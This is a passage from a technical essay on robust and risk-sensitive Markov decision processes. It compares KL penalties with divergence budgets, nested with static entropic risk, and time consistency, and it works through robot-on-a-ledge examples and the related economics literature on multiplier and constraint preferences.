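so $\theta = 1/\lambda$. (The paper prints the weight as $\theta$ itself, but its own definition of the entropic risk implies $1/\theta$.) Equivalence here means that the two problems have the same optimal action in every state, whatever the costs and probabilities.

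Osogami's proof works backward through the steps instead of comparing trajectory distributions. It uses two properties of the entropic risk. Adding a known cost changes the risk by exactly that amount, and the risk of a total equals the risk of its conditional risk, just as an average equals the average of conditional averages. Each application of the one-step formula produces one KL term, and the proof collects these terms by induction.

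A more general version lets the adversary also change the distribution of each step's cost, with the same penalty per nat. The matching risk-sensitive problem replaces each random cost by its entropic risk before adding up the costs. If the noise in a step's cost is independent of the next state, this gives the same objective as the exponential utility of the raw total cost. Osogami adds that the penalty can vary between states and actions, so a designer could penalize the adversary more for changing parts of the simulator that engineers have measured well. With a varying penalty, the objective is still a step-by-step entropic risk, but it is no longer the exponential utility of a total.

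In the second equivalence, the adversary has a hard limit and can multiply any nominal probability by at most $1/\alpha$ at each step. The robust MDP is then equivalent to applying conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, to the value of the next state at every step. Osogami extends this result to weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, a class of coherent risk measures. The limit is then a concave function $g$, and the adversary can assign a total probability of at most $g(t)$ to outcomes with total nominal probability $t$. With a single small $\alpha$, the adversary can assign zero probability to the good outcomes, and a suitable $g$ prevents this.

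CVaR gives different answers when computed step by step and on the total. With $\alpha=0.5$ and the two ledges, the stepwise adversary doubles the chance of a gust on each ledge to 0.2, so the chance of success becomes 0.64 and the value 6.4. CVaR on the total instead doubles the 0.19 chance of failure, which gives 6.2. The entropic risk gave 6.03 both ways.

*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) cites a theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer that explains this. Among convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the outcome, the entropic risk is the only one with this consistency. Hau and colleagues also warn against overgeneralizing the link between risk and robustness. For example, maximizing the CVaR of the total return does not reduce to a robust MDP with a separate limit at each step.

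### Discounting the penalty or leaving it undiscounted

Write $\rho_\lambda[X] = -\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[e^{-X/\lambda}]$ for the entropic risk value. The nested objective applies it at every Bellman backup:

$$V(s) = \max_a\big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho_\lambda[V(s')]\big\}.$$

The static objective applies it once, to the discounted return:

$$\max_\pi\ \rho_\lambda\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

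At $\gamma=1$ the two coincide, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) note in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, a survey of the field. They part when $\gamma<1$ because the entropic risk does not scale with the stakes. Multiplying a gamble by $c$ also changes the effective weight, by a rule that Hau and colleagues prove:

$$\rho_\lambda[cX] = c\,\rho_{\lambda/c}[X].$$

The static objective multiplies the reward at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the effective weight on the divergence penalty at that time is $\lambda/\gamma^t$. This weight grows with time, so the adversary weakens. With $\gamma=0.9$, the weight is about ten times its initial value after 22 steps.

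Suppose two independent payoffs are each worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The first arrives now, and the second arrives one step later. The discount factor is 0.5 and $\lambda=5$.

| Objective | First payoff | Second payoff | Total | Chance the adversary gives the second payoff of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 | 0.10 |
| Static | 7.53 | 4.21 | 11.74 | 0.23 |
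| Nested | 7.53 | 3.76 | 11.29 | 0.45 |

Discounting halves what either adversary can take from the second payoff. In the static problem the price stays at 5 per nat, so the adversary tilts the odds less. In the nested problem the price falls by half as well, so the adversary tilts the second payoff exactly as much as the first. Written as penalized problems, the two objectives are

$$\text{static: } \min_p\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_t\big(\gamma^t r_t + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_t\big)\Big],\qquad \text{nested: } \min_p\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_t\big)\Big],$$

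where $r_t$ and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ are short for the reward and the divergence at step $t$. The nested version is the penalized robust MDP defined earlier.

The discounted penalties also add up to a single penalty on trajectories, though not to the plain KL divergence. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, define a discounted relative entropy in continuous time. In discrete time, with $P_t$ for the distribution of the first $t$ transitions, it becomes

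$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,\hat P_t) = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^{k+1}\,\mathrm{KL}_k\Big].$$

Expanding each divergence on the left with the chain rule gives the right side, because step $k$ appears in every term with $t>k$ and those terms have total weight $\gamma^{k+1}$. If the episode ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, the formula means that the adversary is penalized only for changes to the part of the trajectory that takes place.

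Hansen and colleagues show that in continuous time, with Brownian noise, the penalized game and the nested risk-sensitive problem have the same Bellman equation. For a single state variable with noise of size $\sigma$, the adversary picks a push $h$ in units of the noise. The push changes the growth of the value by $\sigma V' h$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda h^2/2$. The best push is $h=-\sigma V'/\lambda$, which lowers the objective by $(\sigma V')^2/(2\lambda)$, the local variance of the value divided by $2\lambda$. The variance formula is exact here, whereas it was approximate for the single ledge. The adversary can only push, because changing the size of the noise would make the divergence infinite.

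### Caution that fades and caution that lasts

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that the nested problem has a stationary optimal policy, one that depends on the state but not on the time. Their conditions are essentially those of the ordinary problem. They use an example from Jaquette (1976) to show how the static problem differs.

Every other period, an agent chooses between two gambles. The bold gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, for a mean of 2. The cautious gamble pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 1.4. The discount factor is 0.5 per period and $\lambda=1$. An agent that maximizes the mean always takes the bold gamble, and the nested agent always takes the cautious one. The static agent takes the cautious gamble first and the bold gamble at every later choice. It prefers the cautious gamble only while the discount applied to the payoffs is above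 about 0.456, and by the second choice that discount is 0.25.

If the static agent solves the same problem again from its second choice onward, it picks the cautious gamble again, so its original plan no longer looks optimal. Researchers call this time inconsistency. An agent that replans at every choice would keep planning to take the bold gamble next time but never take it. Adding the elapsed time to the state removes the inconsistency, because the agent then knows how far its effective weight has risen. Hau and colleagues compute such policies with a Bellman equation whose weight changes with time. After some horizon $T'$, their policies switch to the ordinary risk-neutral policy, and the resulting loss shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{2T'}$.

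Hansen and Sargent observe in *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control* (1995, reprinted 2014) that in earlier discounted models the effects of the risk parameter "wear off" and the policy converges to the ordinary one. This was one reason to look for another formulation. It is a serious drawback when the aim is to protect against simulator error. A simulator is usually no more accurate at step 50 than at step 1, so there is little reason for the adversary to weaken as the episode goes on.

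The nested objective, however, is hard to interpret. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) gives ease of interpretation as the main appeal of static measures. A static value describes the distribution of the return, while a nested value can differ between two policies with identical return distributions. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that a nested value can depend on the order in which rewards arrive. For example, at a discount factor of 0.5, a payoff of 10 now and a payoff of 20 one step later, each with probability 0.9, have the same distribution of discounted returns. At $\lambda=5$ both gambles have a static value of 7.53, but the nested value of the later one is only 5.38, because the adversary acts on the full 20 before the discount applies.

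The choice can affect results in practice. Hau and colleagues compared a time-varying risk level with a constant one on three small planning problems, scoring the policies with a risk measure built from static entropic values. Both methods scored 50 on a river-swimming task. On an inventory task, the time-varying method scored 294 and the constant one 290. On a population task, the time-varying method scored −7,020 and the constant one −8,291. The scoring favors the static objective by construction, so the population result is good evidence that the policies differ but weak evidence that the static one is better in general.

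Even when a policy is time-consistent, the designer still has to argue for the objective, because almost any sensible policy is time-consistent under some objective. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts from any policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs nested risk measures under which it is time-consistent.

### Stationary solutions for both players

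Zhang and colleagues prove the equivalence for the nested, discounted, infinite-horizon problem. Their theorem covers every convex risk measure with its matching penalty, including the entropic risk with the KL penalty. The policy can randomize and use the whole history, and the adversary can choose new dynamics at every step. Even so, the optimal policy is stationary and deterministic, and the adversary's best reply is a single fixed set of transition probabilities, tilted by the optimal values.

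The first step is to show that the Bellman backup is a contraction. If two estimates of the value function differ by at most $\delta$ in every state, their entropic risk values also differ by at most $\delta$, and choosing the best action cannot widen the gap. Multiplying by the discount factor $\gamma$ then leaves a gap of at most $\gamma\delta$ after one backup. Repeated backups therefore converge to a unique function $V^\star$ from any starting point. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 backups reduce the error by a factor of at least 100.

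It remains to check that $V^\star$ is the value of the game. Let the policy take the best action according to $V^\star$, and let the adversary choose any dynamics $p$. The entropic risk value is a minimum over all dynamics, so

$$V^\star(s_t)\ \le\ r_t + \gamma\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_p[V^\star(s_{t+1})].$$

After we apply the same inequality to $V^\star(s_{t+1})$ and each later value through $T$ steps, the right side contains the penalized return so far plus a remainder of $\gamma^T\,\mathbb{E}_p[V^\star(s_T)]$, which vanishes as $T$ grows. The policy therefore guarantees at least $V^\star(s_0)$ against every adversary. If the adversary uses the tilted dynamics, the inequality reverses for every action, so no policy can get more than $V^\star(s_0)$. Together, these bounds show that the value is the same whichever player commits first.

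The definition differs from the standard one when the policy randomizes. Zhang and colleagues compute the entropic risk separately for each action and then average over the policy's choices:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_\lambda[V^\pi(s')\mid s,a]\big\}.$$

The Markov risk measure, which Ruszczyński introduced in 2010, counts the policy's own randomness as part of the risk. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between an action that always leads to a state worth 10 and one that always leads to a state worth 0. Before discounting, the average is 5, but the entropic risk of the combined gamble is 2.83 at $\lambda=5$ because this measure's adversary can bias the coin. In the robust version of the measure, the set of permitted dynamics therefore generally depends on the policy, unlike in an ordinary robust MDP.

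The two definitions agree for deterministic policies. They also have the same optimal value under the entropic risk, because choosing randomly between two actions is never worth more than taking the better one. The optimal values can differ when training adds an entropy bonus, since the best policy may then be random. The equivalence that Zhang and colleagues prove still holds, because the bonus only changes the reward.

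The separate treatment of actions also helps with policy gradients, which improve a policy by small steps in the direction that raises its value. Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient has the usual form, except that the trajectories come from the adversary's dynamics instead of the nominal ones. They also prove gradient domination, which means that a policy with no direction of improvement is globally optimal. By contrast, they cite Huang and colleagues' result that Markov risk measures can lack this property even in small problems with full information.

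The convergence theorem covers tables in which every action probability is a separate parameter. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy found is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after

$$K\ \ge\ \frac{16\,|\mathcal{A}|\,M^4}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$$

steps, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $1/M$ is a lower bound on how often any policy visits any state under its worst-case dynamics. The same technique gives $M^2$ for ordinary MDPs, and it is an open question whether the extra factor is necessary. With 10 equally likely starting states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the general bound $M=100$ gives $K\approx3\times10^{15}$. The theorem establishes that the method converges, but says nothing useful about how long a real run would take.

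It also assumes exact gradients. A nominal simulator cannot supply the adversary's trajectories, so Zhang and colleagues switch to a value-based method when they learn from data. Neither proof covers neural networks. A neural network policy does not have a free parameter for every state and action, so a point with no direction of improvement may not be optimal. Fitting values with a restricted class of functions adds an error after each backup, and the combined operation may not be a contraction.

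### Pushes and parameters that stay fixed

All of these proofs let the adversary choose any distribution within the nominal support, but an adversary that can only apply a force has fewer options. Suppose the robot rolls along the middle of a narrow path, noise with variance 1 moves it sideways by a normally distributed distance $x$, and its value there is $-x^2$. At $\lambda=5$ the entropic risk value is $2.5\ln0.6=-1.28$, and the KL adversary attains it by raising the variance to 1.67. A fixed push of size $f$ lowers the expected value by $f^2$ but adds a penalty of $2.5f^2$. The force adversary therefore does not push, and the value stays at the nominal mean of −1.

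Training against pushes would not protect this robot against stronger noise. In a single step with Gaussian noise, the two adversaries are equivalent when the value is linear in the next state, because tilting then shifts the noise without changing its spread. They are also equivalent in the continuous-time Brownian model if the force acts through the same channel as the noise. Otherwise, the adversary's best force gives a penalized value at least as high as the entropic one.

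Many real errors are in a parameter that stays fixed for a whole episode, such as the robot's mass. A stepwise adversary can choose a different value at every step, so it is at least as strong as one that must keep the same value throughout. On the two ledges at $\lambda=5$, an adversary that must choose one gust probability for both chooses about 0.38, which gives a penalized value of 6.08, compared with 6.03 for the stepwise adversary. The difference is small because the stepwise adversary's two choices, 0.33 and 0.45, are close.

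The error can also go the other way if the nominal model averages over an unknown parameter. Hau and colleagues prove that for the entropic risk only the average transition probabilities matter, provided that the model is redrawn independently at every step. Suppose the chance of a gust is either 5 or 35 percent, with equal probability, and each of ten crossings earns a reward of 10 without a gust and 0 with one. The mean total is 80 whether the chance is redrawn for each crossing or stays fixed for all ten. The standard deviation, however, is 12.6 if the chance is redrawn and 19.0 if it stays fixed, because a high chance of gusts then affects every crossing. An adversary that tilts the averaged model one crossing at a time accounts only for the smaller standard deviation.

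Each crossing is evidence about the wind, so a planner can represent the fixed parameter by adding its current beliefs about it to the state. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) applies a nested risk measure to this kind of parameter uncertainty and gives time consistency as a main reason. Adding beliefs to the state makes the planning problem much larger than the nominal simulator's, because each state then includes a probability distribution over models.

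## Proof on penalties against budgets: when the two adversaries differ

At a single state, a KL budget and a KL penalty both lead the adversary to tilt the nominal probabilities exponentially, and every binding budget has a penalty weight that produces the same tilt. The two problems can still have different solutions because the matching weight varies across states and actions.

### The dual of a KL budget

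Fix one state and action, and write $\rho_\lambda[V]$ for the entropic risk value as before, with $\rho_0[V]$ for the worst value that has positive nominal probability. The claim is that

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[V] = \max_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\rho_\lambda[V]-\lambda\varepsilon\big\}.$$

Take any $p$ within the budget and any $\lambda>0$. Since $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)-\varepsilon$ is at most zero, adding $\lambda$ times this quantity cannot raise the total:

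$$\mathbb{E}_p[V]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_p[V]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)-\lambda\varepsilon\ \ge\ \rho_\lambda[V]-\lambda\varepsilon.$$

The second inequality follows from the one-step formula, so the right side of the claim never exceeds the left. For equality, let $\lambda$ be the value whose tilted distribution $q$ has a divergence of exactly $\varepsilon$. Then $\rho_\lambda[V]=\mathbb{E}_q[V]+\lambda\varepsilon$, so the right side is at least $\mathbb{E}_q[V]$. This is at least the left side, because $q$ is within the budget.

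Such a $\lambda$ exists whenever the budget is binding. As $\lambda$ falls from infinity to zero, the divergence of the tilted distribution rises continuously from zero to $\ln(1/\hat p_{\text{worst}})$, where $\hat p_{\text{worst}}$ is the nominal probability of the worst outcome. On the ledge this limit is $\ln 10\approx2.30$ nats. If the budget exceeds this limit, the adversary can make the fall certain without using the whole budget, and the best $\lambda$ is zero.

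For the gamble on 10 or 0 with a budget of 0.408 nats, the expression inside the maximum is 5.37 at $\lambda=4$, 5.49 at $\lambda=5$ and 5.41 at $\lambda=6$. The maximum, 5.49, equals the penalized value at $\lambda=5$, which is 7.53, minus the adversary's penalty of 2.04.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* gives the corresponding dual for every f-divergence and explains why its algorithm uses a penalty. Searching over $\lambda$ can produce unbounded gradients, which can stop stochastic gradient methods from converging. A penalty fixes $\lambda$, which keeps the gradients bounded.

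### A constant budget needs a different penalty weight at every state

Multiplying every value by $c$ does not change the budgeted adversary's best choice, but it multiplies the penalty weight that produces the same choice by $c$. An adversary with a fixed penalty weight therefore changes its behavior. The table compares the two adversaries for a prize won with probability 0.9 under the nominal model. With the budgeted adversary, the probability of losing the prize is 0.451 in every row.

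| Prize | Budget of 0.408 nats: value | Matching $\lambda$ | $\lambda=5$: value | $\lambda=5$: chance of losing the prize | $\lambda=5$: divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 5.49 | 5 | 7.53 | 0.451 | 0.408 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 50 | 11.5 | above 0.999 | 2.30 |

The penalized adversary barely acts when the prize is 1, but makes the loss almost certain when the prize is 100. In the second case, almost all of the remaining value of 11.5 is the adversary's penalty.

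For small disturbances the difference has a simple form. The tilted distribution's divergence is about $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(2\lambda^2)$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the matching weight, and substituting that weight into the dual gives the value:

$$\lambda\approx\frac{\mathrm{sd}(V)}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}},\qquad \min_{\mathrm{KL}\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[V]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V]-\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{sd}(V).$$

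A budget subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, whereas a penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance, so doubling all the values doubles the budget's deduction but quadruples the penalty's. The penalty weight that matches a given budget also varies within a problem, because some actions lead to next states with similar values and others could bring a large gain or loss. For this reason *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, which starts from a budget, trains a network to predict $1/\lambda$ for each state and optionally each action.

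A choice between the gamble and a sure payment shows that no single penalty weight $\lambda$ can replace a budget. With a budget of 0.408 nats, the robot refuses the gamble if the sure payment is 70 percent of the prize and accepts it if the payment is 30 percent, whatever the prize. To make the same two choices, a penalized robot needs a $\lambda$ between 0.13 and 0.40 when the prize is 1, and between 13 and 40 when the prize is 100. These ranges do not overlap, so no single $\lambda$ works in a task that includes both prizes.

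The two adversaries can lead to different actions even when their probabilities match. In the original fork example with $\lambda=10$, the robot takes the ledge although the penalized adversary raises the chance of a gust to 23 percent, a divergence of 0.073 nats. A budget of 0.073 nats gives the same chance of a gust on the ledge, but the robot takes the sheltered path. The ledge is then worth 6.91 and the sheltered path 7.29, with no penalty term added to the ledge's value to make up the difference.

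*Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* proves that for every budget there is a penalty weight that gives the same optimal value, and vice versa. This is compatible with the two adversaries differing, because the theorem equates only the value averaged over a given distribution of starting states, not the values at individual states or the policies that attain them.

### Caution at low and high stakes

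The scaling example supports an argument for penalties. A robot makes many minor choices and a few that could destroy it. An adversary with a budget of 0.408 nats lowers the mean of the gamble by 39 percent at every prize, while the penalized adversary at $\lambda=5$ lowers it by only 1 percent when the prize is 1. With the penalty, the robot therefore keeps nearly all its nominal performance on minor choices and becomes cautious only when there is much to lose.

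The same example also supports an argument against penalties. If the prize is 100, the penalized robot prefers a sure payment of 12 to the gamble, while the budgeted robot would want at least 54.9. The simulator's error about the wind does not depend on the size of the prize. If 0.408 nats is a fair estimate of that error, the penalized robot prepares for winds that are far too strong when the prize is 100 and ignores plausible ones when the prize is 1. The penalty weight sets how much guaranteed return the designer will give up per nat of error but does not describe how large the error is likely to be.

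The effect of a fixed $\lambda$ depends on the units of the reward and can change within one training run. If value estimates start near zero and spread out as the policy improves, the adversary starts weak and becomes stronger. A budget keeps the adversary equally strong throughout, apart from errors in the value estimates.

### One budget for the whole trajectory

The budgets so far reset at every step. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) gives the adversary one KL budget for the next state and another for the reward. Both return to their full size at the following step, however much the adversary used.

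Designers can restrict the adversary further by making all the actions in a state share one budget. *Robust φ-Divergence MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2022) studies this s-rectangular limit, which caps the sum of the divergences over all actions in each state. Suppose the robot must choose between two identical ledges with a prize of 10, and the shared budget is 0.408 nats. If the robot commits to one ledge, the adversary uses the entire budget there, and the crossing is worth 5.49. If the robot chooses at random, the adversary does best by splitting the budget evenly. The chance of a fall is then about 0.335 on each ledge, and the value rises to 6.65. Ho and colleagues expect this kind of limit to produce less conservative policies.

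A budget can also cover the whole trajectory, so that $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\le\eta$ for the distributions over complete episodes. Without discounting and with a deterministic policy, the dual above applies with the trajectory as the outcome and the total reward as the value. One $\lambda$ then holds for the entire episode. A penalized problem with a constant weight therefore corresponds to a budget on the trajectory, not to a constant budget at each step. Hansen and colleagues prove the corresponding result in continuous time with discounting. If $\tilde V(\lambda)$ is the optimal value of the penalized problem and $\tilde K(\eta)$ that of the budgeted one, then

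$$\tilde K(\eta)=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\tilde V(\lambda)-\lambda\eta\big\},$$

and the optimal policy under the budget is also optimal under the maximizing $\lambda$.

The converse, from a penalty weight to a budget, needs a further assumption. Hansen and colleagues assume that it does not matter which player commits first. In their model the adversary changes the distribution of background shocks, so the penalty for a given change is the same whatever the decision maker does. At the fork the adversary incurs a penalty only if the robot takes the ledge. The fork therefore falls outside their model, and a penalty weight of 10 could lead to a different route than a budget of 0.073 nats, the divergence the adversary chooses at that weight.

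On the two consecutive ledges, a weight of 5 led to a total divergence of about 0.47 nats. A trajectory budget of that size gives the same adversary, with gust probabilities of 0.33 and 0.45 and an expected return of 3.66. A constant budget of 0.29 nats per ledge has the same expected total but produces a gust probability of 0.39 on both ledges and a return of 3.72. The trajectory adversary does slightly more damage because it can save part of its budget for the second ledge.

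Longer episodes can make the gap large. In a walk of 100 steps with a single ledge and no other risk, a budget of 0.02 nats per step allows a gust probability of about 0.165 on the ledge. An adversary that can pool the budget over the whole walk can use all 2 nats on the ledge and raise the probability to about 0.95.

Planning under a trajectory budget requires one more piece of information, the budget that remains. Without discounting, the remaining budget $r$ obeys

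$$r_t=\mathrm{KL}_t+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\,r_{t+1}(s').$$

On the first ledge the adversary uses 0.20 nats. It assigns 0.41 nats to the second ledge and none to a fall, because after a fall there is nothing left to disturb. The sum is $0.20+0.67\times0.41\approx0.47$. If the planner applies the original 0.47 nats again at the second ledge instead of the assigned 0.41, the gust probability there becomes 0.48 instead of 0.45, and the values used for the first decision are no longer correct.

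The larger state makes the budgeted problem harder to solve directly. Hansen and colleagues show that the extra state is redundant once the weight is fixed, because the current state then determines the remaining budget. They recommend solving the penalized problem and computing the budget from its solution. Trajectory budgets therefore avoid the NP-hardness that non-rectangular sets have in general.

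### Constraint preferences and multiplier preferences

Economists debated penalties against budgets before reinforcement learning researchers did. Hansen and Sargent modeled households and policymakers who distrust their own model of the economy. They called the budgeted criterion constraint preferences and the penalized one multiplier preferences, after the Lagrange multiplier that links them. Constraint preferences are a special case of the older multiple-priors theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in which a person judges each option by its worst expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

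Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, asked which sets of priors let a person carry out an earlier plan without wanting to change it, a property called dynamic consistency. From axioms that include this property, they derived rectangular sets, which a person updates by applying Bayes' rule to each prior separately. A KL budget on the whole trajectory defines a set that is not rectangular. Their remedy for such a set was to replace it with the smallest rectangular set that contains the original.

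Hansen and colleagues replied that in their case the enlargement is very large. A trajectory budget weights each divergence by the probability of reaching the state where it occurs. Making a fall certain on the ledge takes 2.30 nats, but if the robot gets there only once in a hundred episodes, this adds 0.023 nats to the total. Even a tiny trajectory budget therefore permits extreme disturbances in rare states. A rectangular set that contains all of these disturbances must permit them in combination, so it hardly restricts the adversary. Hansen and colleagues prefer to keep the remaining budget as a state variable. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2022) warn that the enlargement can lead to a degenerate decision problem when the decision maker also fears that every model in the set is wrong.

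Epstein and Schneider doubted that a person would stay committed to a leftover budget. Hansen and colleagues answered that a rectangular set also requires a commitment, to particular limits at every date and state, and that Epstein and Schneider do not question it. This seems right, and the choice then depends on the application. An engineer can program a robot to keep track of a leftover budget, whereas an economist has to argue that people behave as if they kept track of one. The per-step budgets common in reinforcement learning are already rectangular, so using them avoids the inconsistency but means accepting the pessimism.

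A second line of work studied what each criterion implies about choices. In *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) axiomatized a class of preferences that contains both criteria. A person with variational preferences maximizes $\min_p\{\mathbb{E}_p[u]+c(p)\}$ for utility $u$ and some cost function $c$, much like the convex risk measures described earlier. One of the axioms weakens one from Gilboa and Schmeidler, as the scaling example requires. Under the original axiom, mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in any proportion, never changes which is preferred. The weaker axiom requires only that the preference stay the same when one sure outcome in the mixture is replaced by another and the proportion is unchanged.

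At $\lambda=5$, a sure 30 beats the gamble on 100, which is worth 11.5. If a lottery with known odds instead gives the person the chosen option with a probability of 1 percent and nothing otherwise, the sure option is worth 0.3 and the gamble 0.89, so the preference reverses. Multiplier preferences therefore violate the original axiom, while constraint preferences satisfy it. Whether the reversal is a flaw depends on whether caution should grow with the stakes.

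*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) identifies Savage's sure-thing principle as the axiom that singles out the KL penalty within the variational class. The principle says that if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Strzalecki notes that the principle has no particular connection to KL divergence by itself, and that KL divergence emerges only when the principle is combined with the other axioms.

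Suppose a north wind, a south wind and a storm are equally likely under the nominal model. Route A gives a reward of 10 in a north wind and 0 in a south wind. Route B gives 4 in either wind. Both routes give the same reward in a storm. The adversary has a budget of 0.1 nats.

| Payoff of both routes in a storm | Route A under the budget | Route B under the budget | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.89 | 4.00 | B |
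| −100 | −52.97 | −53.37 | A |

When the storm is a disaster, the adversary uses nearly all its budget to make the storm more likely. The other two winds stay close to their nominal odds, so A, which averages 5 over them, beats B, which averages 4. A KL penalty avoids this reversal because the storm adds the same term to $\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[e^{-V/\lambda}]$ for both routes. At $\lambda=5$ the robot chooses B in both rows. This favors penalties in practice, because one unavoidable disaster can leave a budgeted policy almost unprotected against smaller, avoidable problems.

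Economists still use both criteria. Strzalecki reports that applied work favors multiplier preferences because they are easier to analyze. Ilut and Schneider (2016) chose multiple priors for a business-cycle model and contrasted them with the smooth penalty of robust control. Other economists have relaxed the assumptions that the two criteria share. Adding the same sure amount to every outcome changes nothing under a fixed budget or a fixed penalty. Xue (2019) instead lets the size of the permitted set depend on the option's utility, so that people can become more tolerant of uncertainty as they grow wealthier.

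### What a budget can guarantee from data

The best reason to keep a budget is that data can determine its size. If the permitted set contains the true dynamics with 95 percent probability, the robust value is a lower bound on the policy's true return with at least 95 percent confidence. Ho and colleagues cite rigorous statistical guarantees for sets built from f-divergences, and a result that these sets are optimal among all data-driven methods for certain worst-case guarantees on new data. Designers can set the radius from statistical bounds or by cross-validation.

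Suppose engineers watch 100 real crossings of the ledge and see 10 falls. In large samples, $2n$ times the divergence between the estimated and true distributions approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom when there are two outcomes. Its 95 percent point is 3.84, so the budget is $3.84/200\approx0.019$ nats. The adversary can then raise the chance of a fall to 0.164, and the gamble on 10 is worth at least 8.36 with roughly 95 percent confidence. Covering 1,000 such state-action pairs at once requires a budget of about 0.082 nats for each, which lets the adversary raise the chance of a fall to 0.24.

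A penalized value can be converted into a lower bound that holds with the same confidence as a bound on the divergence. If the true divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected value is at least $\rho_\lambda[V]-\lambda\varepsilon$, which is the expression that the dual maximizes over $\lambda$. With $\varepsilon=0.019$ nats, a weight of 5 guarantees an expected value of 7.43. The largest guarantee, 8.36, requires a weight of about 18, and other states would need different weights. Over a long discounted problem with a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, the amount to subtract is $\lambda\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or $9\lambda\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

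The budget's guarantee also has gaps. If the engineers see no falls in their sample, they estimate the chance of a fall as zero, and no finite KL budget lets the adversary raise it. Ho and colleagues also provide algorithms for the Burg entropy, which is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped and stays finite when the adversary gives an unseen fall a probability below one. A Burg budget of 0.2 nats would allow a probability of up to 18 percent.

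Statistical coverage also requires a nominal model estimated from real data. A simulator that engineers wrote by hand has no sample size, and they learn nothing about its errors by simulating another million crossings. Any budget around it is then a judgment, just as a penalty weight is. Hansen and colleagues cite a method by Anderson, Hansen and Sargent that calibrates either parameter by how hard it would be to distinguish the disturbed model from the nominal one in a data record of a given length.

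## An exactly solvable case: how the penalty weight sets robustness and its cost

In linear control with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the penalized problem reduces to one equation. Its solution gives the policy for every penalty weight $\lambda$, along with the policy's cost with and without a disturbance. The designer can therefore see what each value of $\lambda$ does to the policy, which makes it easier to choose one.

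### From KL divergence to a charge on force

Let the nominal noise $w$ be normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let the adversary shift its mean to $m$. The log ratio of the adversary's density to the nominal one is

$$\frac{w^2-(w-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{2mw-m^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Under the adversary's distribution $w$ averages $m$, which gives the formula stated earlier for a Gaussian push:

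$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The KL penalty for a push of size $m$ is therefore $\lambda m^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With unit noise, the divergence is 0.125 nats for a push of 0.5 and 2 nats for a push of 2. The same push is penalized less in a noisier simulator, where it is harder to tell from chance.

Control theorists reached this quadratic penalty by two routes. Jacobson's *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (1973) minimized the expected exponential of a quadratic cost. The optimal controller was still linear, and it matched the solution of a deterministic game in which a second player pushes the system. It also depended on the noise variance, unlike an ordinary linear-quadratic controller, which acts as if the noise were zero, a property called certainty equivalence. Whittle's *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (1981) proved that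 a modified form of certainty equivalence still holds. In the version that QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* teaches, the controller plans with pessimistic forecasts instead of the nominal ones.

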